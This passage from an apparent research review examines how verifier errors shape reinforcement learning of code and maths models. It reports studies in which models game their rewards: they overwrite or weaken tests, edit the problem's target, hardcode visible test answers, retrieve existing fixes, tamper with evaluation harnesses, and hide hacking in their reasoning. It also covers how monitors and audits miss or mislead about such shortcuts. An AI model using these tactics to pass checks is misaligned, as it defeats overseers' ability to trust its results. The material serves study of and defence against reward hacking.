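SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests alone. The policy improved faster at the start and less towards the end, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the scores. The poorly calibrated verifier had seemed comparable to SWE-RM at selecting attempts, but training on it gave results a third to a half lower.

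### Training against a frozen verifier

Reddy M and Karmakar measured overoptimisation directly, on tasks small enough to compare every verifier score with the program's true quality. Each program is a sequence of operations from a set of six, such as doubling or squaring a number. Its true quality is the share of eight inputs on which its output matches a hidden program's. The learned verifier predicts this quality without running the program, using counts of single operations and neighbouring pairs. It is fitted to 1,000 executed programs per task.

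The verifier picks the highest-scoring of N random programs. A single random program has an average quality of 0.079, and selection by execution raises this to 0.831 at N = 2,048. The learned verifier's picks are best near N = 512, then fall to 0.104 at N = 2,048, although their scores keep rising. With 16 programs, its picks reach 64% of the quality achieved by execution, but with 2,048 they reach only 13%.

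A larger experiment with ten operations and about ten billion possible programs didn't reproduce this collapse. A simple verifier's picks levelled off at a quality of about 0.19. A stronger verifier's picks kept improving up to the largest N tested, 4,096, where they reached 59% of the quality achieved by selecting by execution. A learned verifier can therefore stay useful under considerable optimization pressure, at least from random sampling.

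Reddy M and Karmakar also trained a policy, the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the Python problems of MBPP. They used GRPO for 400 steps with four different rewards:

- **Frozen verifier.** A simple regression on features of the code, fitted once to 1,600 executed programs from the starting model.
- **Refitted on execution.** The same regression, refitted every 25 steps on test results for 10% of the recent programs.
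- **Refitted on a judge.** The same schedule, with a language model's estimates in place of test results.
- **Execution.** The test results themselves.

| Reward | Final reward | Final test result | Best test result during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen verifier | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Refitted on a judge | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Refitted on execution | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Execution | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

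The run with the frozen verifier ended with the highest reward but the worst programs, which were degenerate snippets of about 17 tokens. Refitting the verifier on execution results reached 86% of full execution's final test result with about a tenth as many test runs. The judge's estimates were a weaker substitute, differing from the test results by 0.32 on average.

The experiment is small, with one run per reward, and Reddy M and Karmakar kept the verifier simple so that overoptimisation would be visible. Every run ended below its best result, including the one rewarded by execution, which fell from 0.687 to 0.460. A faulty verifier therefore can't explain the whole decline in the other runs. Execution is sound here because the tests define what counts as correct. With ordinary test suites, refitting would also train the verifier to accept incorrect programs that pass the tests.

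Refitting doesn't provide a soundness bound, because the policy can still exploit the current verifier until the next refit. Disagreement between the verifier and the sampled test results didn't warn of exploitation either, contrary to Reddy M and Karmakar's prediction. Its correlation with the gap between reward and test results was only 0.06. But if the trainer picks the sample at random, it gives a direct estimate of how many current programs pass the tests.

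It is also unclear which programs a trainer should execute for the refit. In the larger artificial experiment, the verifier improved more from 300 labels for programs it had picked than from 3,000 labels for random programs. On human-written Python programs, with one verifier for all problems, this advantage disappeared, and Reddy M and Karmakar don't know why.

### Guarantees for learned verifiers

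Balcan and colleagues study a verifier that keeps learning while in use. It checks a chain of reasoning one step at a time, and an oracle, such as a human expert, then reveals the correct verdict. They prove a bound on the verifier's total number of mistakes that holds for any sequence of examples, even one produced by a generator that reacts to the verifier.

The proof assumes that the class H contains a perfect verifier. The simplest learner follows the majority vote of the verifiers in H that have agreed with the oracle so far. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining verifiers are eliminated, so if H contains 1,024 verifiers, the learner makes at most ten mistakes.

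A more cautious learner accepts a step only if every remaining candidate accepts it. The perfect verifier is always among them, so this learner's soundness error is zero whatever the generator does, even if the generator is trained on the learner's verdicts. But rejecting a correct step may eliminate only one candidate, so the learner may make up to 1,023 of these mistakes. Nobody has a practical way to check whether every neural network that fits the data would accept a given program, or to confirm that one of those networks is perfect. The guarantee also requires correct labels, and test results are sometimes wrong.

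The majority learner's bound would hold during RLVR too, because it covers any sequence of programs. A policy could fool a verifier learned from a class of 1,024 candidates at most ten times in the run. But the trainer would need a correct label after every verdict, and could then use those labels as the rewards.

The main theorem covers what happens after the labels stop. Generator and verifier first work together on problems from a fixed distribution, and the verifier learns from the oracle's corrections. A second set of problems then serves to select one version of the verifier. In use, the generator proposes steps until the verifier accepts one, and the system returns either a complete chain or "I don't know". Suppose the learner makes at most M_s false acceptances and M_c wrongful rejections on any sequence. With high probability over the training, the chance that the finished system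 returns a wrong chain is at most

ε × M_s / (M_s + M_c),

where the number of training problems grows roughly in proportion to (M_s + M_c)/ε. For M_s = 1, M_c = 99 and ε = 5%, the bound is 0.05%. The system may say "I don't know" much more often.

Unless M_s is zero, this is an average over problems and over the behaviour of the generators used in training. Those generators may react to verdicts within a problem but start afresh on the next. For the system to answer most problems, the generators must also have some minimum chance of proposing a correct next step. If a trainer later updates a generator on the verifier's scores, the theorem no longer covers it.

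Balcan and colleagues also prove that a verifier sometimes has to learn from its own interactions. In their construction, when the verifier rejects a correct step, the generator often responds with one particular wrong step that it otherwise almost never proposes. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so records of its interactions are unlikely to contain this wrong step. A verifier that learns from m such records either rejects a correct step in at least 3/64 of its interactions or accepts a wrong one at a rate proportional to d/m, where d measures the complexity of the class. Learning from its own interactions reduces the rate of false acceptances to roughly 1/m. SWE-RM learned from attempts that agents had made without it, so its training data may also lack the mistakes that agents would make in response to its scores.

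### When audits mislead

Without such a guarantee, a trainer might regularly audit the verifier on the policy's latest outputs and refit it when it does badly. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how this can go wrong if the verifier checks only one part of the task.

Suppose a program must stay within a memory limit and also return the right answers, and the verifier checks only the memory limit. The audit measures its AUC against overall success. If w is the share of failed programs that do respect the limit, then

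AUC = (1 − w) × A_own + w × A_cross.

A_own is the probability that the verifier ranks a successful program above one that breaks the memory limit. A_cross is the probability that it ranks a successful program above a failed one that respects the limit. A perfect memory checker has an A_own of 1. Its A_cross is 1/2, because it can't distinguish a successful program from one that respects the limit but gives wrong answers. Its AUC is therefore 1 − w/2.

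If half the failed programs respect the limit, the AUC is 0.75. Once the policy has learned to save memory, 96% of them might respect it, and the AUC falls to 0.52. The checker then looks hardly better than guessing in the audit, although it is still perfect.

Cieślak and Łubiński observed this with a model that solves school mathematics problems. As training raised the model's success rate from 30% to 65%, the AUC of a verifier for the answer format fell from 0.919 to 0.506, but the verifier's A_own fell only from 0.997 to 0.995.

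Refitting in response can damage a good verifier. In another experiment, on software for processing heart signals, the verifiers checked limits on running time and memory, and ranked violations perfectly. Cieślak and Łubiński then refitted them on recent outputs, using overall success as the label. The AUC for violations of the limits fell by 0.09 to 0.12 for neural networks and by 0.43 to 0.48 for decision trees. When the labels instead recorded whether each output met the limits, one of four verifiers' AUC still fell by 0.235, because the recent outputs contained too few violations. Adding outputs from before the policy's training kept the AUC at 1.

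These verifiers were much smaller than a language model, and Cieślak and Łubiński didn't refit any during reinforcement learning. The misleading AUC doesn't arise if the audit uses labels for the property the verifier is meant to check. For SWE-RM that property is overall success, so this problem wouldn't affect it. The shortage of old failures could affect any verifier refitted only on recent outputs. As the policy stops making a particular mistake, the verifier may stop being able to detect it, and the policy could then be rewarded for making it again.

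## Which verifier errors does training find and amplify?

Test suites and learned verifiers generally have no soundness bound, so during training they will reward some wrong programs. The harm depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to trigger these errors. Random errors mostly weaken the training signal. But if a verifier consistently accepts wrong programs that have a certain feature, training can make that feature common.

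### Random errors

A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the program is correct. Let FPR be its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate, the chance that it rejects a correct program. A correct program then earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR,

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is the reward gap 1 − ε_c − ε_s with average error rates in place of worst-case ones.

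J scales the whole learning signal, because the trainer compares each reward with the mean of its group. If a share p of the programs is wrong, the mean reward is (1 − p)(1 − FNR) + p × FPR. Subtracting this from the two average rewards leaves

- pJ for a correct program, and
- −(1 − p)J for a wrong one.

Suppose a program earns a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise, and a fraction p of the sampled programs are wrong. With a perfect verifier, the reward minus the group mean is p for correct programs and −(1 − p) for wrong ones. Random errors multiply both values, on average, by J = 1 − FPR − FNR, where FPR and FNR are the verifier's false positive and false negative rates. If the FPR is 0.2 and the FNR is 0.1, J is 0.7. With half the programs wrong, the two values are then +0.35 and −0.35 instead of +0.5 and −0.5. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards,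 which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model how GRPO changes the share of wrong outputs over time. The share shrinks towards zero if J is positive, stays constant if J is zero, and grows until wrong outputs dominate if J is negative. In this model, noise that leaves J positive slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up.

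To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. A test suite judged each program, and the researchers flipped its verdicts at random, at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
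| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Training against a verifier only slightly worse than chance removed nearly all of the model's ability, but the model still learned something from a verifier that wrongly rejected 70% of correct programs.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why. On a task that the policy solves 13% of the time, the verifier with the false negatives accepts only about 4% of the programs, so the standard deviation is about 0.19. The verifier with the false positives accepts 74%, and the standard deviation is 0.44. The gap in advantage between correct and wrong programs is J divided by the standard deviation, or about 1.6 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. The order reverses once nearly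 every program is correct, but these runs ended long before that. They also ended with different accuracies, so they don't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

### Planted triggers

Real verifiers' errors are rarely random. A test suite that accepts a wrong program once will normally accept it every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error systematic if it depends on the task and the output. When errors are systematic, the false positive rate can change during training, because the policy can learn to produce outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts.

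One study planted errors in a verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can compute the right answer and track the policy's true accuracy throughout training. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B were each trained for 500 steps against a series of faulty verifiers. Some verifiers flipped verdicts at random. Others rejected correct answers in a common format, accepted answers that were close but wrong, or accepted any output containing a particular word.

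| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects a common answer format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

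Systematic false negatives did little lasting damage, because the policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic.

The two trigger words had very different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. The policy trained with "Certainly" started with that word and then mostly worked the sum out correctly. The policy trained with "python" wrote code it could not run and then made up the result.

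Egashira and colleagues measure this association with what they call the conditional advantage. They sample outputs from the model before training, compute each output's advantage using the correct verifier, and average the advantages of the outputs that contain the trigger. Suppose a quarter of all outputs are correct, so that correct and wrong outputs again have advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58. If 40% of the outputs with the trigger are correct, the trigger's conditional advantage is 0.4 × 1.73 − 0.6 × 0.58, or about +0.35. If only 10% are correct, it is about −0.35.

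The other factor is how often the trigger appears before training. To separate the two, they repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, one training run for each. Gupta and Joshi summarise the predictor as the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Four of the phrases show how it works:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
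|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |

A positive product led to a plateau. Once every output contains the phrase, the verifier accepts everything, all advantages are zero and learning stops, though using the phrase does no harm in itself. Training collapsed when the product was clearly negative, as with "reason step by", where the policy ended up repeating its instructions without answering. The phrase "let me verify" is about as bad a sign as "reason step by" but half as common, and it disappeared while the policy learned to add correctly. This harmless case lies between the plateaus and the collapse, so the product doesn't rank phrases by how much damage they do.

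The overall error rate would not have predicted these outcomes. The models started with an accuracy of about 20%, so a phrase that appears in 12.8% of outputs gives a false positive rate of at most 16%. The verifier has no false negatives, so J was at least 0.84 at the start of the run that collapsed. J could never fall below zero, because the false positive rate cannot exceed 1. Rad and colleagues' model would therefore have predicted learning, or at worst a standstill. It fails here because it assumes that all wrong outputs are equally likely to pass.

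Lowering a verifier's error rate can make training results worse. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepts answers close to the truth and restricted it to close answers on one side, either too high or too low. The restricted verifier makes strictly fewer mistakes, yet training against it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. They suggest that it pushed the policy towards consistently over- or underestimating.

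Making the trigger less reliable helped. When "python" was rewarded only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy stopped exploiting the trigger. One likely reason is that once honest answers succeed more than half the time, they earn more reward than the trigger does.

### Occasional access to a correct checker

A trainer may be able to run a correct verifier some of the time. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with the correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct verifier at one step in ten undid most of the damage in the runs that had reached a plateau. The "python" runs still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the correct verifier at every second step.

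In most of the repaired runs, the false positive rate still rose to 1. The policy kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every output and gave no learning signal, so all the learning came from the correct steps.

Correct labels can also come from audits of individual outputs. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the small model Qwen2-0.5B had to replace digits in a string according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The paper's correction audits some of the accepted answers and uses the labels to make the wrong ones less likely, without slowing the rise in acceptance. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised accuracy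 to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%.

The paper also proves that the training record can't replace such labels. The verifier gives the same verdicts and the policy makes the same updates whether all the accepted outputs are correct or only some, so no monitor that reads only the record can distinguish the two cases.

### Natural errors in a real test suite

The errors in these experiments were planted. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already exist in MBPP, which has only about three tests per problem, compared with about 105 in the extended version, MBPP+. Zhang preregistered the main analysis and the criteria for success before collecting the data.

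Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems, computing the reward from the original tests in one arm and from the extra tests in the other. The arms were otherwise the same, each with five runs of 400 steps. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both arms on 292 new problems.

The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the resulting policy was only 0.20 points worse on the new problems. Zhang had decided beforehand that a drop of 1.5 points would count as harm, and the upper confidence limit for the drop was 0.75 points.

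Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that 47.6% were wrong, and so were real false positives. The rest had other explanations, such as faulty extra tests. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so those programs received all of the positive advantage.

Training didn't make these wrong programs more common. They made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which is no clear trend. The untrained models also produced them. Zhang took 11 problems where a particular wrong output kept earning rewards and sampled solutions from the untrained models. On 9 of the 11 problems, among samples that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, that wrong output was at least as common as it was after training. Sixteen samples per problem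 from the untrained model were enough to predict quite well on which problems wrong programs would later earn rewards.

The result doesn't rule out some harm. Both arms improved by less than 3 points on the new MBPP problems, so there was little improvement for bad rewards to reduce, and a loss of 0.75 points would be at least a quarter of it. On the new problems where the original tests are known to be weak, the policy trained on those tests did 1.6 points worse, but a second model family showed the opposite pattern.

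MBPP differs from the planted triggers in several ways. Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted the word "python" on every task, so a policy rewarded for it on one task could reuse it on all the others. A wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP problem usually doesn't help with the next. The policy could also earn the reward on most MBPP problems by writing a correct program. On problems with no known weakness, Zhang found at least one correct solution in 98.8% of the mixed groups, which are those with both accepted and rejected programs.

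### Inheritance and amplification

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, directly tested whether it matters how many tasks share an error. They start from a simple case in which training preserves the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose the trainer maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy then multiplies the probability of every accepted output for a task by the same factor. If the starting model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and an accepted wrong one 10% of the time, a quarter of its accepted answers are wrong both before and after training.

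Actual training departs from this because one set of parameters serves all tasks. An update that makes a wrong answer more likely on one task also tends to make it more likely on others. On tasks where the verifier accepts the answer, it has an advantage of 1 − V before scaling, where V is the policy's overall pass rate. On tasks where the verifier rejects it, the advantage is −V. If a share u of the tasks accepts it, the average push is

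u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

Training tends to amplify a wrong answer if the verifier accepts it on a share of tasks larger than the policy's pass rate, and to suppress it if the share is smaller. The pass rate rises during training, so the same error can become more common at first and rarer later. This comparison assumes that the model is equally likely to give the wrong answer on every task. In general, each task is weighted by how often the model gives that answer on it and how strongly updates carry over between tasks.

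Li and colleagues tested this with a 101,706-parameter transformer that multiplies single digits. The task has 64 possible questions and 100 possible answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. The verifier always accepted one wrong answer per question, which kept the false positive rate constant. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

In the main experiment, about 12.8% of the starting model's accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer passed on only one question, training reduced this to 2.5%. When one wrong answer passed on all 64 questions, the rate after training was 16.0%, which was not clearly different from the start. With a learning rate three times as high, this shared error grew by 60 percentage points. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the model, so that updates from one question could not affect another, it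 no longer mattered whether the questions shared a wrong answer.

The learning rate affects whether training suppresses or amplifies an error, as well as the size of the effect. At the two highest rates, training amplified even errors that passed on a single question. At every rate where training converged, an error became worse when more questions shared it, but the number of questions needed for amplification varied with the rate.

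The benefit of repairing a verifier can depend on which errors are removed, not only on how many. Li and colleagues compared two repairs, one aimed at a universal error and the other at errors specific to single questions. Both removed the same number of wrong acceptances, so an audit that only counts errors would have rated them equally. At the higher learning rate, repairing the universal error led to an accuracy 38 points higher than the other repair did. At the lower rate, the difference was 8 points.

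They hypothesize that the same mechanism explains the conflicting results on language models, but nobody has measured how widely the relevant errors are shared in those experiments. Zhang's false positives also held steady, although under the theory training should suppress errors confined to single problems. Sharing can't fully explain the results either, since "let me verify" passed on every task and still disappeared.

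### A checker that tests only the labels

A shortcut that works on every task can also arise without anyone planting it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a benchmark in which a model is given descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker runs the rule on the same trains and accepts it if every label comes out right. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule that explains the labels.

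GPT-5-nano did this on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. GPT-5 did so on 4 of 1,000 tasks, and GPT-4o never did. Some of these lists look like rules. For example, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has one of several particular cars, and named each car.

Helff and colleagues changed the check by renaming the trains and cars before running the rule. "Train0" might become "t1", while a red car stays red. A real rule still works, but a list of the old names fails. The new names resemble a verifier's fresh random coins, but the check blocks only this one shortcut and gives no bound for others.

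Olmo-3-7B was trained once with each check, using rewards of up to 10 points, to see whether training causes the behaviour. When the original check supplied the reward, its scores agreed with those of the renaming check until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score under renaming stalled, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. When the renaming check supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

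### What decides whether training finds an error

Training can amplify a verifier error only if the policy can produce outputs that trigger it. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote the word, and training proceeded as it would have with a correct verifier. They also tried a verifier that accepted any output whose length fell within a certain range. The policies had difficulty exploiting this error, and the false positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3.

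Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) give a similar example outside arithmetic in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained models with about 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, a task where they could compute exactly which reasons mattered. One faulty verifier checked that the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to cite almost everything, and its score under that verifier reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A language model can easily add irrelevant reasons, but it could not exploit random errors in reading the explanations, which only weakened learning. An audit before training predicted which kind of outcome each verifier would produce, but not the size of the damage.

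The starting model's tendencies matter because accepted behaviours compete with each other. Li and colleagues show that if two answers to the same question earn the same reward, ordinary gradient training favours whichever is already more common. In a simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, accuracy rose along with the reward when 10% of the accepted outputs were wrong at the start. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

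Correct programs earn rewards less often on hard tasks, so training has fewer of them to reinforce instead of shortcuts. Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 in the ten harder ones, across all the models they tested. In Zhang's experiment, on problems where every accepted sample from the starting model had failed the extra tests, only 14.9% of the mixed groups contained a correct solution. A policy has little chance of learning the right program from the verdicts on such problems, because a correct program is rarely there to be rewarded.

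Longer training gives the policy more time to find an error in the verifier. Olmo-3-32B used no shortcuts on the train benchmark, but Olmo-3.1-32B, which had more reinforcement learning in the same setup, used 13. If Helff and colleagues had stopped their training run at step 200, they would have seen nothing wrong. Zhang extended the MBPP experiment to 800 steps for two model families and again found no growth in rewarded false positives, but for one family the extended runs had less than a 50% chance of detecting a rise of four percentage points.

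These experiments covered few model families. Most of the training runs used Qwen or OLMo models. Zhang added a DeepSeek and a Llama model, each with just over a billion parameters, and Arunkumar and colleagues added Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The largest model was OLMo3-32B, which Egashira and colleagues trained for 250 steps. It showed the same delays, plateaus and collapses as the smaller ones. Even random errors can affect families differently. In experiments by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, and 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although this corresponds to a J of 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning.

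## What happens when the policy can act on the verifier or see its secrets?

In the experiments on verifier errors, the policy could influence a verdict only through the answer it submitted. A coding agent often has more options because it works in a shell, edits repository files and may have network access. It may be able to change the tests, read the expected answers or look up somebody else's fix. A soundness bound for the tests doesn't apply if the agent can rewrite them.

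### The isolation assumption

In an interactive proof, the prover and the verifier are separate machines that share only the claim and a channel for messages. Soundness error is a property of a particular verifier, so a prover that can edit the verifier's program faces a different verifier, which may accept everything. Some protocols, such as the one for non-isomorphic graphs, also rely on the verifier keeping secrets. Similarly, an agent that can read a test suite's expected outputs can store them in its program.

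The claim also has to stay fixed. If the prover can edit the claim, it can replace a false one with an easier true one, and the verifier will correctly accept a claim other than the one it was meant to check.

Looking up an existing fix doesn't break any of these rules. In the proof model, the prover may get its answers from anywhere. A copied fix is as correct as the original, so a test suite that accepts it makes no error about the code. But the trainer wanted to reward the policy for repairing the bug, and the tests don't check how the policy got its patch. The policy then learns to look for existing fixes, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

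### Overwriting the tests

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which tampering is easy to measure. The model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. The reward comes from running the returned test on the returned solution. A second score, which training never uses, checks the answer against the original problem. An output is a hack if it earns the reward but fails on the original problem.

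Khalifa and colleagues trained eight Qwen and Llama models in this environment. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles instead, although they could have edited the files too.

In a second experiment, those six were fine-tuned before the reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data was 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the returned tests. About 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had produced without being asked. In the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to hack in 80% to 90% of their attempts. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

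At least for Qwen2.5-7B, the hacks in the training data caused the hacking. With those examples removed and the rest of the training unchanged, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. A model that resists a few hacks in its training data may not resist more. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% when hacks made up 5% of a set of 2,000 examples.

The two kinds of training also led to different hacks. Qwen2.5-7B replaced the test with one that accepts everything. Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no examples, changed the problem instead. Asked to reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it changed the target to 175, because 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175. Making the test file read-only would have stopped Qwen2.5-7B but not Qwen2.5-3B, since the test read the target from the file that Qwen2.5-3B was editing.

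Training in this environment also increased hacking on other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A language model identified these hacks, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels. The trained models hacked HumanEval by hardcoding the answers to the visible tests, which write protection can't prevent.

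### Hacking that fails, recedes and returns

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, the ability to overwrite the test function for medium and hard LeetCode problems. The prompts never suggested using it. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing all the tests. In all five runs of each model, training went through three phases:

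1. For about ten steps, many outputs rewrote the tests, but the new tests still made real checks, which the models' own programs failed.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that couldn't fail, and this soon dominated training.

An audit during the second phase would have found tampering in decline and might have concluded that training had eliminated it.

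Wu and Tang attribute the models' return to tampering to a shortage of honestly earned rewards. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still went back to tampering. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update. Lowering this limit from 50 to 10, out of 256 outputs per step, made both models return to tampering sooner.

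However, a rewrite that always works still earns more reward than honest solutions unless the policy solves every problem. The rewrite earns 3.5 points every time, while a policy whose programs all compile but solve 80% of the problems earns 0.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.9 on average. Honest rewards can at most make the policy less likely to discover the rewrite, so Phi-4-mini's good behaviour on easier problems over a 200-step run is weak evidence about what would happen in a longer run.

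In Wu and Tang's comparison, the simplest remedy worked better than two penalties for suspected hacks. One penalty relied on a language model as a judge. The other lowered the model's reward when its internal activations resembled those it had on sentences about taking shortcuts.

| Training of Phi-4-mini | Outputs that tamper when they can | Problems solved when tampering is impossible |
|---|---|---|
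| With write access | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| With write access and a judge's penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| With write access and an activation penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Without write access | 2.5% | 15.2% |

Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern. Training without write access cut its tampering rate from 78.9% to 1.9% and raised the share of problems it solved from 1.9% to 6.8%. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler than their method. They left the tests writable to study tampering and don't present this as a typical setup.

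Telling a model not to cheat is a poor substitute for taking away its access to the verifier and its secrets. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four models learned to hack during reinforcement learning on code when their system prompts described three ways to do it. Prohibitions in the prompt delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised it. All four also learned to hack when the prompt didn't mention hacks and they knew about the test environment only from documents they had been trained on earlier.

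When Khalifa and colleagues added a prohibition to the prompts for Qwen2.5-7B, hacking fell below 20%, but with the stricter wording the model stopped solving puzzles. Penalising hacks preserved its accuracy. In their environment, a trainer can detect a hack by comparing the returned files with the originals. But a trainer who has the originals could also run the original test on the original problem, so that the edits would earn no reward.

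### Monitoring agents in real repositories

Agents that repair software need to read and edit many files, so deciding what to forbid is harder. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes training tasks built from changes to public GitHub projects, where the original fix may still be available. The team removed later commits from each repository's history and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it.

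Despite the precautions, an automated review of one model's attempts still found evaluation-harness tampering in 8.3% of them and retrieval of existing solutions in 4.3%. The model passed 60.0% of its tasks overall, but only 41.5% when it tampered with the harness and 72.3% when it retrieved a solution. These figures suggest that the precautions had made tampering less effective, though agents may also tamper more often when a task is too hard for them.

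The Qwen Team then added a behaviour monitor to the reward. It works as follows:

1. The system records each attempt's commands, network accesses, version-control operations, opened and edited files, and final patch.
2. The monitor compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix.
3. If a pattern matches, a penalty lowers the reward.
4. At intervals, a reviewing agent examines recent attempts for new shortcuts and adds recurring ones to the list, since the Qwen Team expects any fixed verifier to fail as the policy improves.

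In a run without the monitor, the pass rate on three versions of SWE-bench could rise while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts. Late in training, the rate of "clean" passes, meaning those that didn't trigger the monitor, fell sharply. With the monitor in the reward, this didn't happen. The final results were:

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Flagged passes, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
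|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

The last column is the sum of the other two. The monitored policy passed fewer tasks on every benchmark, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the policy that relied on shortcuts.

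A pass counts as clean if the same kind of monitor used in training does not flag it, so shortcuts that the monitor misses count as clean passes. The penalty also gives the policy an incentive to use such shortcuts. The fall in flagged passes to 0.56% therefore puts no upper bound on the shortcuts that remain. However, undetected shortcuts could explain the whole gain in clean passes only if they accounted for passes in about a fifth of all attempts.

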